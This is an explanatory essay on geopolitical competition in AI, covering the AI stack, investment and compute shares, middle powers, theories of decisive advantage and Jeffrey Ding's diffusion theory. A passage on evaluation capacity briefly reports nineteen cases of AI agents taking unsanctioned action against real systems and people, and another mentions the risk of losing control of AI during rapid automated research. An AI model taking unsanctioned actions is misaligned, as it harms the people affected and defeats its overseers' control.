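# Geopolitical competition in AI, and whether a country can decline to invest without losing strategic position

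## What does it mean to invest in AI, or to decline?

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers mines, power stations, chip factories, data centres, software and the people who use it, and a country can take part in some of these and not others. Many governments now treat AI as a matter of national power as well as industry. They usually reason that the countries that lead in AI will dominate markets and world politics while the rest depend on them, so no country can safely stay out. This reasoning leaves open which parts of AI a country needs to take part in.

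The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies them using a Californian statute's threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. This is a convenient approximation, since the threshold stays fixed as the frontier moves. Developers above the threshold are American or Chinese. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general models, but their estimated training compute is below it. France and Canada are therefore middle powers, countries with substantial wealth and institutions but no developer of frontier models. The paper also applies the term to states such as Kenya and Nigeria, whose rules may matter even though their economies are smaller.

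Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then download and run this "open-weight" model, and nobody can recall the file. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, which they can later withdraw. Much of the case for investing also concerns possible future systems rather than today's products. These include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work.

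### The AI stack and who controls it

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI depends on. The number of layers is a matter of judgement. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count 14, which they divide into 137 elements. Six are enough here: minerals and energy, chips, data centres, models, applications and skilled people.

China is strongest at the bottom of the AI stack. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, rank the United States as a leader in every layer except physical inputs, and China as a leader in that layer as well as in others. According to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a commentary by the investor Heffernan, China added more than eight times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Countries without an AI industry can also contribute at the energy layer. The Gulf states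 have cheap fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold air, which cuts the cost of cooling.

Chips have the fewest suppliers of any part of the AI stack. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's compute (the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American firms also rely on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch firm ASML does not ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, which is a large part of why Chinese chips lag. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI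 compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The United States is far ahead in data centres. It hosts 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but that count includes both warehouses of office servers and sites that train frontier models. Counts of AI facilities alone are more informative. GZERO Media cites an Oxford University tally in which American operators run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese operators 39 and European operators six. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026.

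The United States and China are much closer at the model layer. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on a ranking of user preferences. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the broader American lead is about six and a half months. Chinese companies also release many of their strong models with open weights, so outsiders can enter this layer more cheaply than any other, at least as users. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Notable models are not necessarily frontier models, and the Korean ones are not on a par with the best.

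Applications are the products and machines built on top of models. American firms dominate the general-purpose platforms but are weaker in factories. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Japan and Germany have decades of factory operating data. Finally, skilled people move between countries. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how Britain's research ecosystem nurtured the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million, and how a steady stream of researchers left for the United States.

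"Control" is ambiguous here because a supplier may have its headquarters in one country and do the work in another. Liu and Turobov separate the two. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither hosting the headquarters nor hosting the work gives a government command of the activity. A government can regulate a foreign-owned plant but cannot easily tell its parent company whom to serve, and a domestic company may manufacture abroad, under another state's law.

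Rankings need the same caution. Tanner and colleagues list the European Union as a leader in every layer of the AI stack except chips, even though no European company trains a frontier model. "Leader" here means ranking high internationally, which doesn't imply self-sufficiency. They conclude that almost no country could build the full stack alone, so they treat AI sovereignty as a matter of degree. Following that approach, sovereign AI is a state's capacity to develop, run or control AI without needing permission from a foreign government or company. A state may have this capacity for some uses, such as tax administration, but not for others, such as its air force.

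### How much money, and where the chips are

In the most quoted comparison, from Stanford HAI, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures cover only private money, and in China much of the money comes from the state. Stanford estimates that government funds have put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*. Even if all of that had arrived in 2025, the Chinese total would have been less than $200 billion, still well below the American one. Neither Chinese figure includes other state support, such as cheap land and power.

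American public spending on AI, by contrast, is small. Stanford HAI reports that the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, around 7% of what private investors spent in 2025 alone. When American officials talk about national investment in AI, they are mostly talking about decisions that companies make.

Capital spending, by contrast, is what companies pay for buildings, chips and other equipment. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. That now looks low, because Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' guidance at the end of October and reached $720–740 billion for the first four without Oracle. Amazon plans about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*,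 gives the same two figures. Heffernan quotes a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for all five American companies and about $102 billion for four large Chinese companies. On that measure the American lead is between seven and eight to one, well below 23 to one.

Not all of this spending goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. Readers also can't tell from a company's worldwide total which country the equipment is in. Google estimates that its servers and networking equipment have a useful life of about six years, so if a country stopped buying, its stock would age quickly.

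Compute is probably the best single measure of capacity, and here the answer for China depends heavily on the question.

- **Where the chips are.** Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. For the first half of 2026 alone the American share was 78%, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.
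- **Who owns them.** Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere puts at roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a very wide margin of error. The five big American companies owned 71%.
- **Who can use them.** ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. It arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Against Stanford's world total of 17.1 million that would be about a sixth, though the two counts do not share a method, and ChinaTalk vouches for its own only to within a factor of ten.

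Everyone else may also use chips that they do not own or that are located in another country. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. A laboratory in Toronto or Seoul can rent a machine in Texas. The small shares of middle powers in these tables therefore understate what their researchers can ordinarily run. The shares better indicate what those researchers could still run if a foreign supplier stopped serving them.

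### Four things a country can pay for

The first is training frontier models, which only American and Chinese developers do now. Japan and South Korea support smaller efforts. Japan's Noetra project, which builds models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Japan would have its own models but rely on a foreign company's chips.

Owning compute is a separate decision from training a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large data centre with American partners, and the European Union opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories". A government can want such facilities just to serve its hospitals, universities and start-ups.

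A third kind of investment, which gets less attention and costs far less, is in officials who can test AI systems, write sensible contracts for them and notice when one fails. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that others build, and in July 2026 it reported nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its evaluations. A ministry without such staff has to rely on the seller's claims. However, Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the authority to act on their own findings.

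A country can also invest in adoption, which means getting firms, schools and public offices to use AI well. Singapore focuses on training people and on uses in finance and urban planning, and works with Amazon's cloud business to spread AI among Singaporean companies. Countries that build AI do not automatically adopt it widely. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but only 28.3% of people there use generative AI, according to Whale Alert's *Stanford HAI 2026 US still leads in models data centers and investment*.

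### Three ways to decline

Since a country can accept some of these and refuse others, "declining to invest in AI" describes at least three situations.

A leading power, meaning the United States or China, could decline by slowing down. Both already have frontier developers, so slowing down would mean forgoing the next step, such as a larger training run, a more capable model or another year of data centre construction. The country that slowed would risk its lead, or its close second place, against one identifiable rival. The US government would have to restrain private companies, because its own budget pays for so little of the work.

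A middle power may choose not to build its own AI models and instead buy access to foreign ones, rent compute or download open weights. It may still spend heavily on testing and adoption. It has no lead at the frontier to give up. It often turns down a second-rate national model, which should be compared with the best model on the market.

A country may also adopt little or no AI, sometimes as a matter of policy but more often because of its circumstances. In Indonesia, which has over 280 million people and a big digital economy, Chatham House finds that gaps in skills and literacy limit use. Such a country forgoes whatever AI would add to its productivity, whether the models are built at home or abroad.

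People can easily apply an argument about one case to another where it doesn't hold. Evidence that the United States would suffer from a pause doesn't help Belgium decide whether to train a model. If Belgium can prosper with bought software, it doesn't follow that the United States can safely stop. The cases can also overlap, since a leading power could hold back its most capable training runs while putting existing AI into all its hospitals.

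### What a country stands to lose

Strategic position has three parts: economic weight, military security and freedom to decide without coercion. All three are relative to other states, so a country can grow richer every year and still lose strategic position if others grow faster.

A country's economic weight and its freedom of action do not have to rise and fall together. If a middle power buys the best foreign models, its firms may become more productive and its economic weight may hold up, but its freedom shrinks because another government can put pressure on the supplier. Brookings describes this as keeping formal sovereignty while losing practical control. If the country instead requires its ministries and companies to use a weaker domestic system, it gains independence but may become less competitive, a risk that Tanner and colleagues warn about.

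An army may be unable to use a foreign company's cloud for intelligence analysis, for fear of leaks or remote interference, even if the same cloud serves the country's banks well. An ally's protection can make up for that weakness, though the ally will then have some say in the country's decisions. A state can also have leverage without a frontier model. Taiwan and the Netherlands each have a company that the whole chip industry needs, which gives other governments a reason to hesitate before cutting them off.

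Over decades, the three parts affect one another. A shrinking economy cannot pay for a modern army indefinitely, and a supplier that can threaten to withdraw a service can also raise its price. How fast this happens depends on how large an advantage the best AI gives to whoever has it. Those who expect leadership in AI to bring dominance assume the advantage is large enough that a country without it would decline in all three at once.

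## Why would leading in AI bring dominance?

The case for that assumption has five steps, though the people who rely on it seldom set them all out:

1. AI raises a country's economic and military power.
2. Early leads compound, because better AI helps a country improve both its AI and its economy faster than others can.
3. The leader sets technical standards and captures foreign markets.
4. A country that falls far enough behind cannot catch up.
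5. So every state that can invest in AI must do so.

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) argues that the United States and its allies must win the AI race because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". The plan doesn't explain why a country that came second couldn't recover. It compares the AI race to the space race, in which the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit but the United States later overtook it.

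Vice President J. D. Vance had made a similar case in Paris five months earlier. He compared AI to the invention of the steam engine, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promises to keep American AI the "gold standard" and to make the United States the "partner of choice" for other countries. He also claims that the United States has every component of the AI stack, but the country relies on Taiwanese chip factories.

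Chinese leaders talk about advantage too. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of the need to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage" in AI, as translated in Sinocism's *April Politburo study session*. The state newspaper China Daily used "first-mover advantage" in the subheading of its report, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025). The rest of Xi's message was more defensive. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) stresses self-reliance and practical applications. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, he also described AI as an international public good and wanted common technical standards soon.

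The best-known source for the claims that leads compound and that laggards never recover is *Situational Awareness*, an American essay series published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". President Trump has since voiced the idea too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence.

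The argument that leading in AI brings advantage has a moderate and an extreme version. In the moderate version, the leader gains ordinary advantages such as faster growth, better weapons, export income and influence over standards. In the extreme version, it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead big enough to enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that only the extreme version describes a race in the strict sense, because a race has a finishing line. Countries compete over economic output indefinitely, and one that trails this decade may lead in the next.

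### Markets and standards

Developing a frontier model costs about the same whether a million people use it or a billion. If it costs $10 billion, that is $10 per user with a billion users and $200 per user with 50 million. The larger seller can charge less or keep more profit, and the profit helps pay for the next model. Other companies also write software for the popular system, workers learn it, and regulators draft rules with it in mind. A customer who switches a few years later has to replace all of this, so a rival with a slightly better product will struggle to win them over.

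The White House wants allies to adopt American technology at every layer of the AI stack, and plans to offer them "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. It also hopes that American open-weight models will become global standards in some areas of business and research, which would bring influence even where users pay nothing. The leader can then pressure customers who depend on it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes how leading AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models during a dispute over taxes or content rules.

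Customers are locked in more firmly to chips than to models. A country that has filled a data centre with one company's chips cannot cheaply replace them. An office can much more easily switch between two models that do similar work, especially if one has open weights. The White House warns that countries will "turn to our rivals" if the United States fails to meet foreign demand, which assumes that those countries can still choose another supplier.

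The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most from AI just because they lead in frontier models. Part of the gain goes to whoever uses the models well, and the history of how inventors and adopters fared with earlier technologies can help estimate how large that part is.

Lock-in can make a leader rich and give it power over its customers, most of which are middle powers. It gives the leader much less power over a hostile rival with a large home market, which can refuse the product and build its own, as China is doing. To dominate a rival of that size, the leader would need an advantage that compounds faster than market share.

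### AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers could use their models to do AI research, producing better models that would do the next round of research faster, and so on. Researchers call the runaway form of this loop an "intelligence explosion". In his summary of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were making AI about half an order of magnitude (a little over threefold) more efficient each year. Ten years at that pace would multiply efficiency by 100,000. He expected hundreds of millions of automated researchers to make the same gain in a year or less. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

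If AI speeds up its own development, a short lead could become a large one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each generation of AI halves the time needed to develop the next, from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. The leader completes its fourth generation after 22.5 months. A rival on the same path has completed only one by then, so it is three generations behind even though the delay is still six months.

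The result reverses if research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up. Suppose each generation takes 50% longer than the last: 12 months, 18, then 27. A six-month lead is half of the first generation but less than a quarter of the third, so the rival gets relatively closer. Nobody knows which pattern will hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that adding compute and data brings diminishing returns, which favours the follower, but that better algorithms might avoid this for a while. Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a country with most of the world's compute would have an advantage even if its ideas leaked.

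Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. His argument holds only if superintelligence compresses about a century of military progress into a decade, so that each year of lead equals ten or more years of ordinary progress. Without that compression, a two-year lead is only two years of ordinary progress, a gap that armies have often coped with. It is also disputed whether any lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

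Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the picture of a single threshold. Holders of the extreme view tend to imagine some level of AI that dominates everything below it. Perhaps no single step does that. If level 30 dominates level 15 but not level 29, the leader needs to be a long way ahead, and its rivals have several ways to prevent that:

- **Copying.** A rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. It needs only ordinary paid access.
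- **Theft.** On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth would stop the most capable state attackers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three. Stolen weights would erase most of a lead overnight, provided the thief had the chips and skill to use them.
- **Sabotage.** A state that expected a rival to dominate it would have strong reasons to attack the rival's data centres, by hacking or with missiles.

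People who expect leadership in AI to bring dominance also worry about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says superintelligence could be an "unmatched strategic advantage" but warns that American laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage. Aschenbrenner thought that unless the laboratories improved their security, China could steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities. His forecast of dominance therefore depended on security improvements that he did not see under way.

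The best reply is that the same loop might stop the leaks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do the research, no human staff will know the secrets and no human spy can join the team. The commenter also argues that the side with better AI will be much harder to hack. This is plausible for research inside a data centre, but it protects the leader less once it sells the results, because customers can still study what they buy.

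However, the country that comes first gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, driven by fast, automated research, raises the risk of losing that control because everyone involved has less time to notice and fix mistakes.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without fighting or threatening anyone if its economy grew faster than everyone else's for long enough. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the ratio of its output to everyone else's is about 1 to 3. If this ratio grew by 10% a year, it would triple to 1 to 1 in about 11.5 years (ln 3 / ln 1.1), and the United States would produce half of world output. Producing 90% would require a ratio of 9 to 1, a 27-fold increase, which would take about 35 years.

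| Yearly growth relative to everyone else | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55.5 | 166.4 |
| 5% | 22.5 | 67.6 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 34.6 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 12.6 |

Aschenbrenner expected growth in the tens of percent a year and thought the leaders' economies would "trounce" the others within a decade at most. A country that started with 25% of world output and grew 30 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world would indeed have about 82% after ten years. If it grew 10 points faster, it would have 46%. In its fastest decades, China grew at roughly 10% a year while the world grew at about 3%, a gap of around 7 points. China was also catching up, largely by adopting technology that others had developed.

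The main reason to doubt that AI could produce a gap of 10% or more is that thinking is only part of production. If design and planning take half the time needed to build a factory, and AI makes them ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before. Even instant design and planning would only double the speed. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make this point about procurement and manufacturing, and the White House itself identifies slow adoption in large organisations as today's bottleneck.

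Those who expect explosive growth reply that AI will eventually run robots, which will build more robots, so physical production would speed up too. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought guesses that soon after AGI the stock of machines and buildings could double about once a year. Expert opinion is split. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. However, Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

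The figures in the table also depend on other countries getting nothing from the leader's technology. If half of the extra growth spills over to them, a gap of 10% becomes roughly 5%, and the times in the table double. The effect is more drastic if other countries eventually get everything the leader has, but five years late. The leader then pulls ahead for five years, after which everyone grows at the same rate and its share of world output stops rising at about 35%. With a ten-year delay it stops at 46%, and the leader would need to keep its technology to itself for more than 11.5 years to pass half of world output.

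The American lead in models is around half a year, far short of that. Even a one-year delay would raise the leader's share from 25% to only about 27%. The true delay is probably longer, because spreading a technology through a whole economy takes longer than copying a model. Each year of delay would also matter more if the growth gap were larger. With a gap of 30% a year, a five-year delay would raise the leader's share to 55%.

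Forethought argues that a lead would widen after AGI, because output could buy more labour in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size and the constant k sets the pace. If two economies of 100 and 80 follow it separately, the smaller is at 133 when the larger reaches 200, and at 286 when the larger reaches 1,000. The lead grows from 25% to 250% without any difference in technology or skill. The equation reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can describe only a phase that ends when growth reaches some physical limit.

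Trade changes who benefits, because countries that trade freely grow like a single large economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and didn't trade with the other countries, they would together outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before its size becomes an advantage. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (An eightfold rise from 25% would exceed 100%, so the comparison must apply to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) Britain, though, started from a much smaller share. A bloc is the more realistic candidate, since by Forethought's count the United States and its allies already produce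 more than half of world output.

Cutting off trade would also damage the leader's economy, since no country is self-sufficient. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography. Forethought argues that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the damage. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, their shares would stay the same, and an economy that doubles every year would soon make up the loss. The leader could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

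Forethought regards the spread of technology as the most serious objection, and I'd expect most readers to agree.

American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because the factories, workers and raw materials that make AI valuable are mostly in other countries. German workers might use an American system to learn how to build better robots in an existing German factory. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales and accept losing some customers to Chinese suppliers.

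Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, against authoritarian states. So far the US government has not shown that discipline. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds commercial deals and looser export controls instead of the security clampdown that Aschenbrenner predicted.

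If a bloc of countries with 51% of world output can leave the other 49% behind, a smaller group inside the bloc could later do the same to its partners. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure partners worried about this. Middle powers would have the most to fear, since they would be the partners left behind.

Even a temporary lead in AI could bring permanent dominance if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. The Earth receives about a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that captured the rest first could stay dominant after others had caught up in technology. This is the most speculative part of Forethought's case, and it depends on other countries not intervening.

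### What each version recommends

The moderate version of the claim is fairly safe to accept. AI already brings in export income and gives suppliers leverage, and even modest effects on growth would matter over decades. The extreme version holds only if research accelerates sharply, the leader's secrets stay secret, rivals fail to interfere in time, and the leader keeps control of its own AI. If each had a 60% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, and they were independent, which they are not, all four would happen about 13% of the time. But a government that took even a 13% chance of foreign domination seriously would have reason to act on it.

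What a leading power should do depends on the kind of advantage AI brings. If the advantages are ordinary, it should sell its AI widely, help its own firms and hospitals adopt it, and compare each extra billion with other uses of the money. Coming second would be a bearable loss, and so would a delay for safety testing. If leading brings a decisive strategic advantage, wide sales are a mistake because they help rivals catch up, and the leader should guard its laboratories and withhold its best systems. Its rivals would have reason to consider sabotage or even preventive war, and both sides would have more to gain from an agreement to stop.

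The White House plan would combine the two policies by exporting the full AI stack to allies and denying advanced chips to adversaries. It would also press allies to adopt the same controls. This approach is consistent if the contest is between blocs, but it requires the technology to spread through dozens of friendly countries without reaching adversaries. The plan therefore proposes location checks on advanced chips.

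Neither version shows that every middle power that can invest must do so. If the advantages of leading are ordinary, a middle power can weigh building a national model against investing in adoption, skills or a stronger position in some layer of the AI stack that others need. If a lead of months between the United States and China could decide everything, a national model several generations behind would not protect a middle power. The country would do better to secure a place in the leading bloc or press the two rivals to hold back.

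A country that adopts little or no AI has the most to fear from the moderate version, in which it gives up some growth every year while its neighbours do not. In the extreme version, its choice hardly matters because the winner could dominate other countries whether or not they had adopted AI.

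## Do the gains from a technology go to the country that invents it?

The case for racing to build the best AI depends on the assumption that whoever builds it gets most of the benefit. Political scientists have two theories of how technological revolutions change the ranking of great powers, and only one supports that assumption.

The older theory, leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton in the 18th century or chemicals in the late 19th. The country that pioneers such an industry has the world market nearly to itself for a while, and the profits and export earnings pay for wider power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". American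 officials applied this reasoning to Japan in the 1980s, fearing that its lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's foremost economic power (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024).

Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, proposed the rival theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In his diffusion theory, a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, even if another country invented it. A general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time, has uses in almost every industry, and becomes more valuable as people invent things to use with it. The standard examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding tests how general AI is by comparing it with electric cars. He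 concludes that AI is the more general technology because advances in AI will change how firms make electric cars, while better electric cars do little for AI.

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that a technology has an impact only once people use it. Nearly every sector can use a general-purpose technology. As a rough illustration, suppose a new industry makes up 5% of an economy and grows by 20% a year. It adds about one percentage point to national growth. A technology that raises output by only 1.5% a year across industries that make up 80% of the economy adds 1.2 points. Over 30 years, those 1.2 points would make the country about 40% richer than it would otherwise be, and few industries can grow by 20% a year for that long.

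The theories also differ on timing. In leading-sector theory the biggest gains come soon after the invention, while in Ding's they come decades later. Factories, for example, gained little from electric power at first, because owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Making this change in thousands of factories required many competent engineers, so Ding emphasises what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, courses and professional associations that produce them. Leading-sector theory implies that governments should spend more on basic research and the most gifted scientists.

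### Three industrial revolutions

Britain's industrial output and total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) began their steep rise decades after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. This doesn't fit leading-sector theory, which takes Britain between about 1780 and 1840 as its obvious case and predicts that cotton and iron carried it ahead soon after the great inventions. France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs. Ding thinks Britain's advantage was ordinary mechanical skill. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped mechanisation spread from trade to trade. He told a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank, that he is only trying to explain how technology contributed to Britain's rise if it was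 the driving force.

Leading-sector theory implies that Germany should have gained the most from the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, because its chemists and chemical companies led the world. The United States was sending its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. Yet the United States ended the period with the most productive economy. Its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and they applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did. Ding attributes this to the American system for training mechanical engineers in large numbers. However, in *Research*, a summary of his own work, Ding describes both America and Germany as overtaking Britain in this period, so leadership in chemicals may well have helped Germany even though it didn't put Germany first.

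By the 1980s Japanese firms led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and leading-sector theory predicted that Japan would overtake the United States. Japanese productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it, according to figures Ding gave The New Bazaar, but never surpassed it. Computers spread through American service industries as well as factories, and American productivity surged in the 1990s, while Japan's services stayed far behind its best manufacturers. Ding's explanation is that American universities could each design their own computing courses as demand changed, whereas Japan's education ministry tried to direct software teaching centrally. American firms also recruited software engineers from abroad, which Japan's strict immigration rules made difficult.

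Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the theories predict opposite outcomes for it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen call the case strong support for diffusion theory in their contribution to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding.

The Soviet Union is a fourth case, and it complicates comparisons between AI and the space race. The Soviets reached orbit first, and by 1970 they spent a larger share of their national product on research and development than any other country, but the United States built the thriving satellite economy. Ding argues that Soviet planners could meet production targets, but that small and medium-sized firms had little reason to adopt new technology. However, central planning held back the Soviet economy in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the failure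 was due to poor diffusion.

### Skills and computers in many countries

Ding also used statistics to check whether his theory applies beyond the great powers. He tested whether countries with better training in software engineering used computers more widely, using a broad sample of countries. Drezner's review is otherwise quite critical, but he accepts that the book's quantitative evidence strengthens the argument.

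This tests only half of the theory, the link from skills to adoption. The ranking of great powers has changed too few times to test statistically whether adoption affects it. Wealth also complicates the result, since rich countries tend to have both more programmers and more computers. Ding cites other research in which signs of adoption, such as the number of books published about a technology, predicted long-run productivity growth better than patents or research spending did.

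### How far the history can be trusted

Drezner and colleagues stress that with only three industrial revolutions to compare, it is easy to find some institution that the winners had in common. Wei and Solingen object that Ding identifies good skill infrastructure by looking at which countries succeeded, when he should specify in advance what it consists of. Ding concedes that he doesn't give a precise recipe. He replies that the form changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but the function was always to spread and standardise engineering knowledge. This is a fair answer as history, but it doesn't help a minister choose between two training schemes.

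Another reviewer, David Kang, has a simpler explanation, which is that Japan was too small to match the American economy. He puts its population at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the output per person. Ding says the true figure was about half, but even then Japan would have needed twice the American output per person, which nobody expected. Ding replies that he measures power by size and efficiency together, and that Japan came close on both. In the early 1990s, its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%.

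Those two numbers can't be on the same basis, because a country with half the people and 85% of the output per person would have a little over 40% of the total output. The 71% probably reflects market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. Kang's objection therefore seems stronger than Ding allows. It matters for China, which has four times America's population and could match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding points out that China is still at about 65% of American output and further behind in productivity. But economic weight also depends on total output, so a large country can become powerful without being especially efficient.

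Wei and Solingen raise the possibility that countries with an early monopoly on a technology are also the ones most likely to spread it widely. American companies pioneered much of the computer industry, so the American boom of the 1990s doesn't show how a country would have done by adopting computers without inventing any. Late 19th-century chemistry is better evidence, because the United States was clearly behind in that field. Even Ding doesn't claim that invention is irrelevant. When his interviewer at The New Bazaar listed being close to the frontier as one of the theory's conditions, he did not object.

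I think the most serious gap for a country deciding whether to buy AI from abroad is that the historical cases mostly describe how technology spread *within* a country. A factory that bought a foreign machine tool in 1900 owned it, and its mechanics could repair or even copy it. But when a hospital rents a foreign AI model over the internet, the supplier can withdraw it. Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks of this kind, which Ding's theory barely covers.

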